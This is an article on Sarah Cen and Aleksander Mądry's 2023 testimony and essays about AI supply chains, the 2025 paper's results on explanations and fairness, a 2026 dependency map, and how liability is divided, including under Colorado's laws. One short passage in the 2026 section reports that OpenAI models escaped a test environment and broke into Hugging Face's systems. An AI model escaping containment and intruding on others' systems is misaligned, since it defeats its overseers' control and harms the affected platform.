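# Sarah H. Cen and Aleksander Mądry on AI Supply Chains, Responsibility and Auditing

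## The authors, their policy writing and the US debate of 2023

Sarah H. Cen and Aleksander Mądry are computer scientists who, in 2023, wrote congressional testimony and a series of essays on how the United States should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Cen was then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Mądry was one of her two advisers, and a small group of colleagues wrote with them. A firm that wants software to screen job applicants seldom trains its own model. It buys components from other firms, which have often built them on components from still other firms. Cen, Mądry and their colleagues called this network of companies and components (models, datasets, tools) the AI supply chain. They argued that most AI products come from such chains, that the law must specify who in the chain is responsible for harm, and that outside auditors need defined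 access to the systems they check.

### Cen and Mądry

Cen came to MIT in 2018 from Oxford, where she wrote her master's thesis on vehicles that track their own motion by radar. She places her research at the intersection of machine learning and AI accountability. Her work on regulation began well before the supply-chain essays. A 2021 paper with Devavrat Shah, her other adviser, dealt with regulating the algorithms that filter social media, and a 2023 paper with Shah and Mądry proposed a way to audit social media platforms. "Engineering systems are not divorced from the social systems on which they intervene," she said in *Living better with algorithms*, an MIT EECS profile of her doctoral work. She finished her thesis, *AI Accountability*, in 2024 and went to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher in computer science and law. Since 2026 she has been an assistant professor of electrical and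 computer engineering and of engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University.

Mądry has taught at MIT since 2015. The biography that accompanied his House testimony, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), describes him as a professor of computing, director of the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and co-lead of the AI Policy Forum. His best-known work on AI concerns robustness, meaning whether a model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone has altered them to fool it. His university page lists *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) and several later papers on the same problem. He was therefore drawing on his own research when he told Congress that AI systems are brittle. The group relied more on its other members for law and markets.

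Mądry also took a job at the top of the supply chain he had described. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells other companies access to large general-purpose models on which they build their own products. In October 2023 it announced a new Preparedness team, which he would lead. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would test the company's most advanced models for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He had probably joined some months earlier. Slashdot's *OpenAI Forms Team To Study 'Catastrophic' AI Risks, Including Nuclear Threats*, which excerpts a TechCrunch report, gives his starting date as May 2023, based on his LinkedIn profile.

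He led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to a job focused on AI reasoning. The company told CNBC that he would still do core safety work, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new assignment a very important research project, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). Mądry has since announced that he is leaving OpenAI to start a venture on the economic implications of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which cites The Verge.

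These dates affect how to read the policy writing, because a company that supplies base models has a direct interest in how the law splits responsibility between itself and its customers. If the LinkedIn date is right, Mądry joined such a company two months after the House testimony and before the Senate testimony and the September essays.

### The writings and who wrote them

Mądry testified twice in 2023, to a House subcommittee on technology on March 8 and to the Senate Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law on June 13. He filed the House statement under his name alone and thanked Cen and five others in it for their help. The group republished both testimonies in the newsletter *Thoughts on AI Policy* under the names of Cen, Andrew Ilyas, Mądry and Luis Videgaray, and Cen's CV credits the same four. Ilyas was a doctoral student who had written many of the robustness papers with Mądry.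 Videgaray is an economist and a former finance minister and foreign minister of Mexico.

The essays form two series. "On AI Deployment" ran from the spring to August and sets out the supply-chain argument, with Aspen Hopkins and Isabella Struckman as further co-authors. A shorter series on accountability and transparency followed in September, written with James Siderius, Cosimo Fabrizio and the legal scholar Martha Minow. The bylines changed from one post to the next:

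| Date in 2023 | Piece | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| March 8 | House testimony | Cen, Ilyas, Mądry, Videgaray |
| Spring | Deployment 1: *We need to talk about AI deployment* | Cen, Hopkins, Ilyas, Mądry, Struckman, Videgaray |
| April 3 | Deployment 2: *AI supply chains (and why they matter)* | Cen, Hopkins, Ilyas, Mądry, Struckman, Videgaray |
| May 1 | Deployment 3: *Who will provide AI to the world?* | Hopkins, Ilyas, Mądry, Struckman, Videgaray |
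| May 21 | Deployment 3.5: *The Diverse Landscape of AI Supply Chains* | Hopkins, Struckman, Mądry, Videgaray |
| June 13 | Senate testimony | Cen, Ilyas, Mądry, Videgaray |
| June 18 | Deployment 4: *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* | Cen, Hopkins, Ilyas, Struckman, Videgaray |
| August 7 | Deployment 5: *Three proposals for regulating AI* | Cen, Hopkins, Struckman, Videgaray |
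| September 5 | Accountability series: introduction | Siderius, Cen, Fabrizio, Mądry, Minow |
| September 5 | Accountability 1: *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* | Cen, Siderius, Fabrizio, Mądry, Minow |
| September 14 | Accountability 2: *Auditing AI* | Cen, Fabrizio, Siderius, Mądry, Minow |

Cen did not write the third deployment post, on who will supply AI, or the dataset post that followed it. Mądry is not listed on the fourth post or on *Three proposals for regulating AI*, so crediting him with that essay's proposals would be a mistake.

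*Auditing AI* is the last policy post by both Cen and Mądry. They continued to do research together, and Cen lists a 2025 paper on AI supply chains with Mądry, Hopkins, Ilyas, Struckman and Videgaray.

MIT's official recommendations on AI policy, the Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs*, cover some of the same topics as this work but name neither Cen nor Mądry as an author. Dan Huttenlocher, Asu Ozdaglar and David Goldston wrote the main brief, a governance framework for the United States. Mądry thanked all three, among others, in his House statement, so the two groups were at least in contact.

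### Washington in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Congress was holding hearings on it within months. The House hearing on March 8, 2023, was titled "Advances in AI: Are We Ready for a Tech Revolution?" Its chair, Representative Nancy Mace, said ChatGPT had written her opening remarks. Mądry appeared alongside former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Scott Crowder of IBM and Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. According to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*, he told the panel that government should not "abdicate" the future of AI to large technology companies. He wanted officials to first ask companies what their algorithms are for and whether anyone can explain them, and he described regulation as an important tool to use afterward.

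Mądry (2023) spent much of *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* on problems that other witnesses also raised that year, including false answers delivered with confidence, bias absorbed from training data, fraud and fake images. He also gave a less common warning about laws that require a decision-maker to give reasons to the person affected. He called it misguided to try to meet this requirement by having a chatbot answer the question "why?", because a language model's fluent explanation tempts people to think they understand how it reached its output, when even experts do not. Rules written for human decision-makers therefore cannot be applied to AI unchanged. His last and longest point was about the supply chain, where he argued that current AI technology is poorly suited to deployment in many layers.

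By May the discussion had turned to licensing. Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16 that the government should create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety rules. In July OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments on safety and security. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework under which an independent body would issue licenses, but Congress did not enact it. GZERO Media's *OpenAI vs. catastrophic AI* described Altman that autumn as touring the world to call for regulation while lobbying for rules that matched his own vision.

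The main federal action was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It required companies that trained models using more than 10^26 computing operations, which no known model had reached at the time, to notify the government and share their safety test results. It also gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, including writing guidance for federal contractors on discrimination when they hire with AI. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The reporting requirements lapsed with it because Congress had not written them into a statute.

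### The complaint about deployment

Early in this debate, a few weeks after the House hearing, Cen, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) argued in *On AI Deployment* that it mostly left out deployment, by which they meant how companies put AI systems into use and which companies do so. They sorted the existing disagreements over AI policy into two kinds. The first was about what AI can do, such as whether language models reason, when cars will drive themselves on public roads, and whether software will replace radiologists. The second was about what AI will do to society, such as whether it will make workers more productive or put them out of work. People's views on these two questions tend to determine how fast and how far they want regulation to go. The group thought it was dangerous to neglect deployment because its details would largely determine AI's effect on society, and current practice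 did "not bode well."

The licensing proposals that followed fit this description. Altman's plan depended on a model's capabilities. The executive order's reporting rule depended on how much computation went into training, a rough proxy for capability. Under either, a developer would have the same duties whether its customers built a podcast app or a tool for rejecting job applicants.

Still, the complaint was somewhat overstated. Cen and colleagues did not survey hearings or bills to show what the debate had left out, and their own list of disputed topics includes authoritarian surveillance, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power over AI. Those are disputes about who uses the technology and for what. The order's guidance on hiring also dealt with a particular use. Few people in early 2023 were discussing a narrower topic, the commercial and technical links between the firm that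 trains a model and the firm that offers the final product to the public.

Mądry's next Senate appearance was on behalf of an upstream company, and he framed the subject differently. On December 6, 2023, he submitted a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum as OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023) focuses on what models can do. It describes evaluations that would track four kinds of catastrophic risk (persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy) and thresholds that would trigger changes to OpenAI's security and deployment procedures. It uses "deployment" to mean OpenAI's gradual release of its own, successively more powerful systems, and does not mention the companies that build on them. Because he was speaking for his employer about one team's work, the statement is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

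### Upstream, midstream and downstream

The vocabulary for the neglected part of the problem comes from a diagram in the House testimony. The diagram has a base model at the top, which is a large general-purpose model that others build on (many researchers say "foundation model"). The testimony's example is GPT, the model behind ChatGPT. Three models with narrower jobs are below it: one summarizes text, one turns speech into text and one extracts key facts. The products are at the bottom: a hiring tool, a podcast app and a personal assistant. The diagram also includes a tool made from a different base model, since one product can use several base models.

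On the path that ends in hiring, one company trains the base model, a second adapts it to summarize résumés or job interviews, and a third combines the summarizer with other components and sells the result as a hiring tool. An employer then uses the tool to choose among applicants. Upstream means nearer the base model, and downstream means nearer the final use. An upstream provider supplies base models or large datasets to other developers. A downstream deployer builds or uses an AI product for a specific purpose, so the seller of the hiring tool and the employer are both downstream deployers. The testimony has no term for the summarizer's position between the two ends. The summarizer is a midstream component, meaning a model or dataset that adapts upstream AI to an intermediate task.

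The chain has few base models at the top and many products at the bottom because base models are expensive to build. Mądry cited estimates that OpenAI had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and run ChatGPT, and he expected the next generation of models to cost much more. An employer who wants help with hiring cannot afford to build a base model, and neither can the specialist firms that sell to the employer. Building on someone else's model is cheap by comparison. He therefore predicted a handful of base models and an "almost Cambrian explosion" of products built on them. As early evidence, he noted that more than 900 organizations already used OpenAI's models in their work, and that Coca-Cola, Spotify and Snap had all announced plans to do the same in a single week in February 2023.

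## Why layered AI systems are hard to regulate

Companies have built ordinary software in layers for decades. An app runs on an operating system and uses libraries that other firms wrote. This arrangement, called the software stack, mostly works. Mądry told the House subcommittee that current AI does not suit such layering. He gave three brief reasons and concluded that policies that do not account for the supply chain's complexity "seem destined for failure."

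### Where AI differs from ordinary software

His first reason was that AI systems are not modular. A component is modular if connecting it to another leaves the behavior of both unchanged. The maker of a résumé summarizer usually starts from a base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Fine-tuning adjusts the same internal numbers that produce the model's other behavior, so a model that gets better at summarizing may also start to treat foreign degrees differently. Afterward, nobody can easily separate the base model's contribution from the summarizer firm's. A later paper, *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), compared modular components to Lego bricks and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup.

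The point is weaker for products that only send requests to a base model and use its replies, since they don't change the base model. But they still depend on it. When the provider updates the model, a product can suddenly behave differently, and its developer may be unable to reverse the change.

Mądry also warned of hidden overlaps in data. Suppose the seller of a hiring tool buys scoring models from two firms to check one against the other. If both models were trained on the same web pages, they may misjudge the same applicants, and the seller will take the matching scores as confirmation. The seller usually cannot see either training set.

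Finally, AI models come without the performance guarantees that reliable validation and auditing would support. Mądry's testimony includes an example, though he used it to make a different point. Asked whether a pound of feathers or two pounds of gold weighs more, ChatGPT answered that they weigh the same, probably because the question resembles a classic riddle about equal weights. A supplier that had tested the model only on that riddle would have missed this error. A company that combines several such components takes on the unknown weaknesses of each, so the product can fail even if every firm in the chain took reasonable care.

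Mądry cited research on the brittleness of single models, but none that measured layered ones. He also overstated the contrast with software. Cen (2025), in a talk that shares the paper's main title, *AI Supply Chains*, explained choke points with a well-known cartoon about ordinary software, in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on a small project that one person in Nebraska maintains. Software and AI differ more in what happens after a failure. Software engineers can often find the faulty library and replace it. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argued that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that make this possible.

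The second deployment post, *AI supply chains (and why they matter)*, described AI systems as underspecified as well as non-modular, according to Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues in the third post, *Who will provide AI to the world?* In machine learning, a system is underspecified when the training data and objective do not settle how the model will behave. Two models can score equally well on a test and then treat new cases differently, so a firm that swaps one base model for another with the same score may change how its product behaves. The second post also distinguished supply chains from value chains and stressed the growing number of specialized upstream providers, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026).

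### How one flaw reaches many products

To illustrate how a flaw can spread, Mądry gave the example of a base model that is biased against graduates of one high school. The cause might be an error in data collection, a problem in training or the unexamined biases of the model's creators. Hiring tools built on the model would likely inherit the bias. A graduate rejected by one employer's software would then face the same bias at other employers that use these tools.

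A shared flaw can lead many employers to reject the same qualified applicant. If ten employers' tools each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the tools share one flaw and always err together, the chance is 20%. Each tool is equally accurate in both cases, so an employer that checked only its own tool would not notice the difference. Mądry saw a similar danger in finance, where many institutions relying on one language model to manage assets might move as a herd.

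He also asked what would happen downstream if a base model suddenly went offline. Both problems get worse as customers have fewer base models to choose from.

### Why there might be few base models

In March 2023 Mądry told the House that very few companies would probably be able to compete at the top of the chain. He was less certain by May, when he, Hopkins and other colleagues wrote in the third deployment post that it was too early to tell whether the supply of base models would be competitive or concentrated. They examined three forces that could concentrate it.

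One was returns to scale. In most industries, extra spending eventually buys less: a toy factory that keeps hiring ends up with a crowded floor and more bureaucracy. AI developers had not yet visibly reached that point, because larger models trained on more data kept improving. Nobody knew how long this would last, and the post argued that the uncertainty favored incumbents. A newcomer would have to bet an enormous sum on continued improvement, and the largest companies could best afford that bet. Some observers expected developers to run out of internet text and improvement to slow. The post countered that transcribed audio and video, images and synthetic data (data generated for training) could extend the supply. Google and Meta also held private data from their other products, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

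Another possibility was data network effects, in which users generate data, the data improve the model and the better model attracts more users. This loop requires a system that learns from its users and improves quickly enough for them to notice. Base models in early 2023 did not meet these conditions. Companies collected users' ratings of chatbot answers but updated their models only every few weeks, perhaps because they feared that users would vote for racist answers to corrupt the training.

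The last force was platform lock-in. iPhone app developers build features around the operating system and one another's apps, which makes the platform hard to leave. The group's case for lock-in in AI depends on its technical argument that AI components are not modular. A downstream firm adapts its product to the quirks of a particular base model, and may have to redo that work if it moves to a competitor's model. The group thought such effects were likely to emerge soon, and pointed to ChatGPT plugins and to Bedrock, Amazon's service for building on base models.

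They also had evidence of competition. Former employees of OpenAI and Google had founded Anthropic, Cohere and Adept, and researchers had made a rough copy of ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on text from an OpenAI model. They concluded only that concentration was hard to rule out. Cen, Hopkins and colleagues repeated this conclusion in June 2023 in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI*. The claim is so weak that hardly any evidence could contradict it. Mądry told the House that only a few companies would compete, a forecast that is easier to check.

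### The supply chain as a graph

In May 2023, four of the group published a dataset of AI-as-a-service supply chains in *Thoughts on AI Policy*, but they only asserted their technical claims about layering. The 2025 paper, published that October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, added definitions, proofs and experiments for some of those claims.

Hopkins and colleagues represent a supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or a dataset, and an arrow runs from one point to another when someone used the first to make the second. If a developer uses a language model and two hospitals' records to build an app that summarizes doctors' visits, arrows run from all three to the app. These three are the app's parents. Its ancestors also include whatever went into the parents, such as the text used to train the language model.

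The graph makes it possible to define the earlier complaints precisely:

- A component is non-modular if different sets of ancestors could have produced exactly the same behavior. Inspecting the component then cannot reveal which set did.
- An interaction is hidden from a developer who can see only *m* steps up the graph if it occurs among ancestors further away. For example, the text behind a base model may also have gone into the dataset that a downstream firm uses for fine-tuning. The resulting model may be overconfident about the repeated material, and the firm will not know to look for this.
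- Control is dispersed when upstream companies can make changes that no adjustment to the final component can cancel.
- A cycle exists when a path of arrows returns to its start. This happens if websites publish articles written by a language model and its developer collects them to train the next version, which may make the model's writing more uniform.

The authors did not estimate how common any of these situations is, and they left computing power out of the graph. They also did not define anything that corresponds to Mądry's complaint about missing guarantees.

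### Explanations passed along the chain

The paper's first case study concerns an employer that must explain why its hiring tool rejected someone. An explanation here is a set of weights, one for each feature of the applicant, that approximates how the score would change if the features changed slightly. For a model *g* and an applicant *z*, it is the matrix *W* that minimizes the average value of

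‖g(z + δu) − g(z) − Wᵀu‖²

where *u* is a random nudge to the features and δ sets its size. LIME, a popular method of this kind, estimates the weights by giving the model many slightly altered inputs and fitting a linear formula to the outputs.

A company that controlled the whole pipeline could alter a résumé and watch the final score. In the supply chain that Hopkins and colleagues model, each firm explains only its own component and passes the explanation down. The last firm combines them using the chain rule from calculus, which means multiplying them together. Every explanation contains some estimation error, and multiplication compounds it. The authors proved that in a straight chain of *d* components, the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

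C₃^(d−1) × (error at the top) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

where C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend partly on how noisy the estimates are. If C₃ were 2, a ten-component chain would multiply the error at the top by 512, before the second term added more. If C₃ were below 1, the bound would level off, so exponential growth is not automatic. The proof also assumes that each firm's estimation error is independent of everything upstream. It therefore leaves out correlated errors, which were Mądry's second worry.

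The authors then simulated branching chains, using small neural networks as components and artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, they compared two explanations for 100 inputs, one computed with access to the whole system and one assembled along the chain. The two differed more in direction as the chain grew longer and as each component had more parents. Someone who followed the assembled explanation would also consistently have to change more about their application to reverse the decision than someone who followed the whole-system explanation.

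The simulation shows that the effect can occur, but not how large it would be in a commercial product. The authors acknowledge that their training conditions were not necessarily realistic and that untrained networks would have served as well. The result also depends on their assumption that a downstream firm would avoid sending altered inputs through the upstream models itself, because doing so can raise its bill by several orders of magnitude. The firm might pay anyway if requests are cheap or the stakes are high. If it does not, a law that requires explanations would have to limit the length and width of the chain, or require greater accuracy from upstream firms as the chain grows.

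### Fairness choices made upstream

The second case study tests what happens to a form of fairness that an upstream provider builds into its model when a downstream firm fine-tunes that model with its own fairness goal. Under the provider's form of fairness, the model's output should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as race or sex, or should depend on it only through other permitted information.

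Hopkins and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that

(ε_v / ε_p) × C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v × C₆

Here ε_p measures how strongly the base model's output depends on the attribute that the upstream provider wanted it to ignore, and ε_v measures the same for the fine-tuned model. The downstream firm wants its model to ignore a different attribute, and η_v measures how far it falls short. The middle term, ‖r‖, is the size of the weights that fine-tuning produces. If the downstream firm undoes the provider's choice, ε_v grows, which raises the lower limit on ‖r‖. Pursuing its own goal keeps η_v small and so reduces the upper limit. The firm therefore has less room to make its model accurate.

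The authors ran the experiment on Waterbirds, a collection of images of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for the sensitive attribute, since water birds appear more often over water. The authors trained base models with 20 random seeds, three definitions of fairness and various strengths of the fairness requirement, then varied the same three settings when fine-tuning them, producing more than 10,000 models in all.

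When the upstream fairness requirement was stronger, the downstream model lost more accuracy for a given level of fairness. The upstream choice also affected the range of achievable results more than the downstream firm's choice did. Whether the upstream and downstream definitions of fairness matched made no consistent difference. The authors stress that these results are not an argument against fairness requirements, because they expect any upstream design choice, including imposing no requirement, to have consequences downstream.

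The experiment's design may explain part of the upstream model's influence, because the authors fine-tuned only the final layer of each network and left the rest unchanged. A firm that retrained the whole network would have more freedom. The models were also small image classifiers, whereas the 2023 essays discussed language models.

In the high-school example, Mądry expected downstream tools to inherit an upstream bias. The study's bird models suggest that a downstream firm can sometimes remove an upstream property, though doing so may reduce accuracy or interfere with the firm's other goals. A regulator who finds no bias in the finished tool therefore cannot conclude that the base model had no effect on it, since removing the bias may have made the tool worse in other ways. The regulator also cannot assume that every tool built on an approved base model will behave as well as that model.

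### The supply chain in 2026

Neither case study involved a real company, so they couldn't show how long actual supply chains are or how many products share a base model. Cen took up that question after moving to Stanford. In her May 2025 talk, she described a tool that would map dependencies between AI companies from press releases, securities filings and other public records. Her team chose public records to learn how much an outsider can find out. They were already finding that confidentiality clauses hid a lot, and that a company might describe the same deal differently in a press release and a filing.

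Cen and colleagues published the map in November 2026. Their software starts from 36 model providers, searches Google for news of their deals and uses a language model to extract who supplies, funds or owns whom. The dataset covers about 9,700 organizations and draws on more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. The team tried to check 50 entries against their sources. It confirmed 45 in full, found one error and could not check the other four, for reasons such as deleted pages.

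The map shows that no company has a monopoly in base models. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic have the most supply relationships, but Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI, Cohere and DeepSeek are also among the top 15. Some of these companies, including Mistral AI and DeepSeek, have released models that anyone can download and run. A customer who downloads one keeps it even if the developer withdraws it, which weakens lock-in.

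Activity is nevertheless concentrated. Among the 1,204 companies with relationships involving models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of those relationships. A standard concentration index gives the same value as it would if about 28 equally connected companies shared all the relationships. These figures count reported relationships, and the authors note that an index based on revenue would probably show more concentration. But their method raises the measured concentration, because a search that begins with 36 model providers will tend to find those providers at the center.

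The evidence on whether concentration is rising is mixed. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the share of the best-connected companies has grown since late 2023. But they also report that the equivalent number of equally connected companies has trended upward, which by their own definition means a more even distribution.

Mądry's forecast of very few competitors at the top has therefore roughly held up, if a dozen or so counts as "very few". The third post's remark about cloud companies looks even more accurate, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all among the six largest suppliers by number of relationships. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the dataset, and in October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Microsoft, one of its main investors. The 2023 diagram missed the layer above the base model. Chips and computing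 power are more concentrated than models on every measure the team used, and NVIDIA has more than three times as many connections across different parts of that network as AMD, which ranks second.

The map partly answers Mądry's question about a base model going offline. It can show dependencies that run through more than one company. ByteDance reportedly reached OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft's cloud service, so a failure at either firm could have affected ByteDance. Cen and colleagues infer from the leading companies' position in the network that it is sensitive to their failure, but they do not measure how quickly a customer could switch suppliers or whether it already has a second one.

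Failures can also spread along routes that a map of who buys from whom does not show. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They got in through a previously unknown software flaw.

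## Dividing responsibility between model providers and deployers

Toward the end of his House statement, Mądry returned to the hiring tool. He imagined that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, had found an employer's AI-powered hiring policy discriminatory. He asked who should take the blame and who should fix the problem. He listed the employer, the company that sold the tool, the curator of the data behind it and the developer of the base model as candidates, but did not choose among them. He also asked whether every company in the chain should have to meet a set of specifications or disclose how it designed its part.

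### What each company knows and can fix

Suppose the hiring tool gives low scores to applicants with gaps in their work history, and that more women than men have such gaps. The employer has the best chance of noticing the disparity, because it knows who applied and whom it rejected. It can have a recruiter reread the rejected applications or stop using the tool, but it cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else. The seller can change how much a gap lowers the final score, but it may never see its customers' hiring records, and it seldom knows what its suppliers trained their models on.

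The data curator knows where the records came from and can correct them, but a correction does not change models already trained on the old version. The base-model developer can change behavior that many products inherit, but it may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring, and a change that improves hiring tools could disrupt products in other fields. Cen and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon," from a 2023 paper by Cobbe and others, to describe how little companies see of the chain beyond the firms they have contracts with.

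Mądry's four candidates do not include the midstream company that summarizes résumés, although its model appears in his diagram. Such a company could help cause an outcome he warned about, in which a system fails "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care," meaning their legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. For example, the company might remove details about family life from its summaries to prevent discrimination. The seller of the scoring model might test it on complete résumés, in which the words "parental leave" explain a year's gap, and find nothing wrong. Once the two models are connected, the scoring model would receive summaries with an unexplained gap and give those parents lower scores, even though both companies took reasonable precautions.

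A court could answer that a careful seller tests the assembled tool. That answer works for this example, but less well if the base model changes after the test or the bias appears only among one employer's applicants. In those cases, the rejected applicant might recover nothing under a negligence rule, which compensates victims only if someone failed to take reasonable care.

The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, who would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. It also proposes joint and several liability for harm from advanced general-purpose systems, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible companies. These rules make compensation more likely, but they do not ensure that the company that pays can repair the tool.

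Another approach is to place responsibility on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) lists this among the factors that shape the design of AI rules, and warns that interventions further upstream are blunter. In the parental-leave example, the least-cost avoider is probably the seller, which could test the finished tool. The answer changes if the flaw is in the base model. If 900 customers each spent $10,000 looking for it, they would spend $9 million in total, while the base-model developer might find it once for much less. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single party should carry the whole burden, because that party would be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

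### Liability through contract terms

Companies may settle how responsibility is divided before lawmakers do. In their fourth deployment post, Cen and colleagues considered what would happen if only a few companies supplied base models. Each provider could offer take-it-or-leave-it terms of service that made the customer responsible for whatever went wrong. Cen and colleagues thought the difficulty of tracing fault through a supply chain would encourage such terms.

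Contracts between the companies cannot stop a rejected applicant from suing, because the applicant never agreed to them, but they do affect which company finally pays. Suppose the seller of the hiring tool has signed an indemnity clause promising to cover the base-model developer's legal losses. If an applicant wins damages from the developer, the seller pays, even if the base model caused the bias. The developer therefore has less reason to fix its model.

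The post urged regulators to monitor liability terms along with pricing, technical updates and preferential treatment of some customers. A dominant provider could raise its prices until it captured most of its customers' profits, or favor one customer over its rivals. It could also change a model without notice or withdraw it, as OpenAI had done with Codex, an early code-writing model. These practices can reinforce one another. For example, an update could make a fair hiring tool discriminatory while the provider's terms of service left the tool's seller responsible for the result. The authors also wanted antitrust authorities to be skeptical when AI companies tried to buy firms at other levels of the chain.

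They cited no actual contract, and their argument depends on suppliers being concentrated, though they had said only that they could not rule this out. Monitoring contracts would also be difficult, since large customers often negotiate confidential terms. Even a regulator that saw every contract would need a rule for dividing the damages, which neither the testimony nor the fourth post provides. They left concrete policy ideas to the next post, *Three proposals for regulating AI*.

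### MIT's framework brief

Huttenlocher, Ozdaglar and Goldston, the MIT leaders whom Mądry had thanked in his testimony, divided responsibility more definitely in *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023). They also used the example of a hiring system built on a general-purpose model, a combination they called an "AI stack." They held that the provider and the user of the finished stack should be primarily responsible for how it operates, and that a component's maker might share responsibility if the component did not perform as promised. In Mądry's example, primary responsibility would fall on the seller and the employer, and a supplier might share it mainly when its component fell short of what it had promised.

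The brief therefore advises companies that build on general-purpose AI to ask how the AI would handle their particular task and to seek enforceable guarantees. It acknowledges that this works only if buyers can demand and enforce such terms. The fourth post gives a reason to doubt that they can: a startup has little leverage over a dominant supplier, and if the supplier promised nothing about hiring, the startup has no promise to enforce when hiring goes wrong.

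But Huttenlocher and colleagues also report that one upstream company, Microsoft, volunteered to take on liability. It promised to defend paying customers of its generative AI products against copyright claims and pay any judgments, as long as the customers had used the built-in guardrails and filters. Competition for customers can evidently move liability upstream as well as downstream, although Microsoft's promise did not cover discrimination.

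In addition to contracts, the brief would require providers to state a system's intended purpose before deployment, so that courts could recognize what the brief calls a "fork in the toaster" situation. People who put a fork in a toaster are to blame for the result, provided that the dangers of electricity are widely known. In most cases, an AI provider would remain responsible unless it could show that it could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse and that the user should have known better.

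Because providers of general-purpose models cannot list every intended use, the brief suggests heavier liability for uses they could reasonably have foreseen but neither blocked nor adequately warned against. A warning buried in pages of small print would not count as adequate. This would partly address the worry raised in the fourth post, because a base-model developer could not escape responsibility for hiring tools just by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service.

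Both groups thought that AI components could interact in unexpected ways, so someone had to examine the whole product. Huttenlocher and colleagues emphasized extending existing rules for human decisions to AI wherever possible, while Mądry emphasized that many of those rules would not transfer unchanged. The difference matters little in practice for his main example, the duty to explain a decision, because the brief also says that AI systems cannot currently explain themselves accurately.

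### Colorado's two laws

Colorado has tried twice to divide responsibility by law. Its 2024 act placed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Under that act, the seller and the employer in Mądry's example would each have been responsible for their own precautions.

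That act never took effect. Many in the technology industry warned that its requirements would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, then challenged the act in court, and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14.

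The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, and mostly concern information:

- A developer must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and must notify them of material updates.
- An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the system's role in the decision.
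- A rejected applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

Mądry had asked whether companies should meet specifications or disclose their designs. Colorado started with a standard of conduct and ended mostly with disclosure.

The act covers the midstream company that he left out. A firm that designs or markets a component for use in hiring systems counts as a developer. The same test applies to a base-model developer, which is exempt if another company builds its model into a hiring system without the developer's actual knowledge. A provider that sells one general-purpose model to thousands of customers may often qualify for that exemption. The act's definitions do not specify whether a dataset is a component, so it is unclear whether a dataset's curator counts as a developer.

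Developers must give deployers documentation and update notices, but the documentation section gives the seller of a hiring tool no matching right to information from its own suppliers. The seller must describe the training data only "to the extent known," so an employer may receive complete paperwork that omits the base model's most important limitations. If nobody tells the seller that the base model has changed, it may have no update to report.

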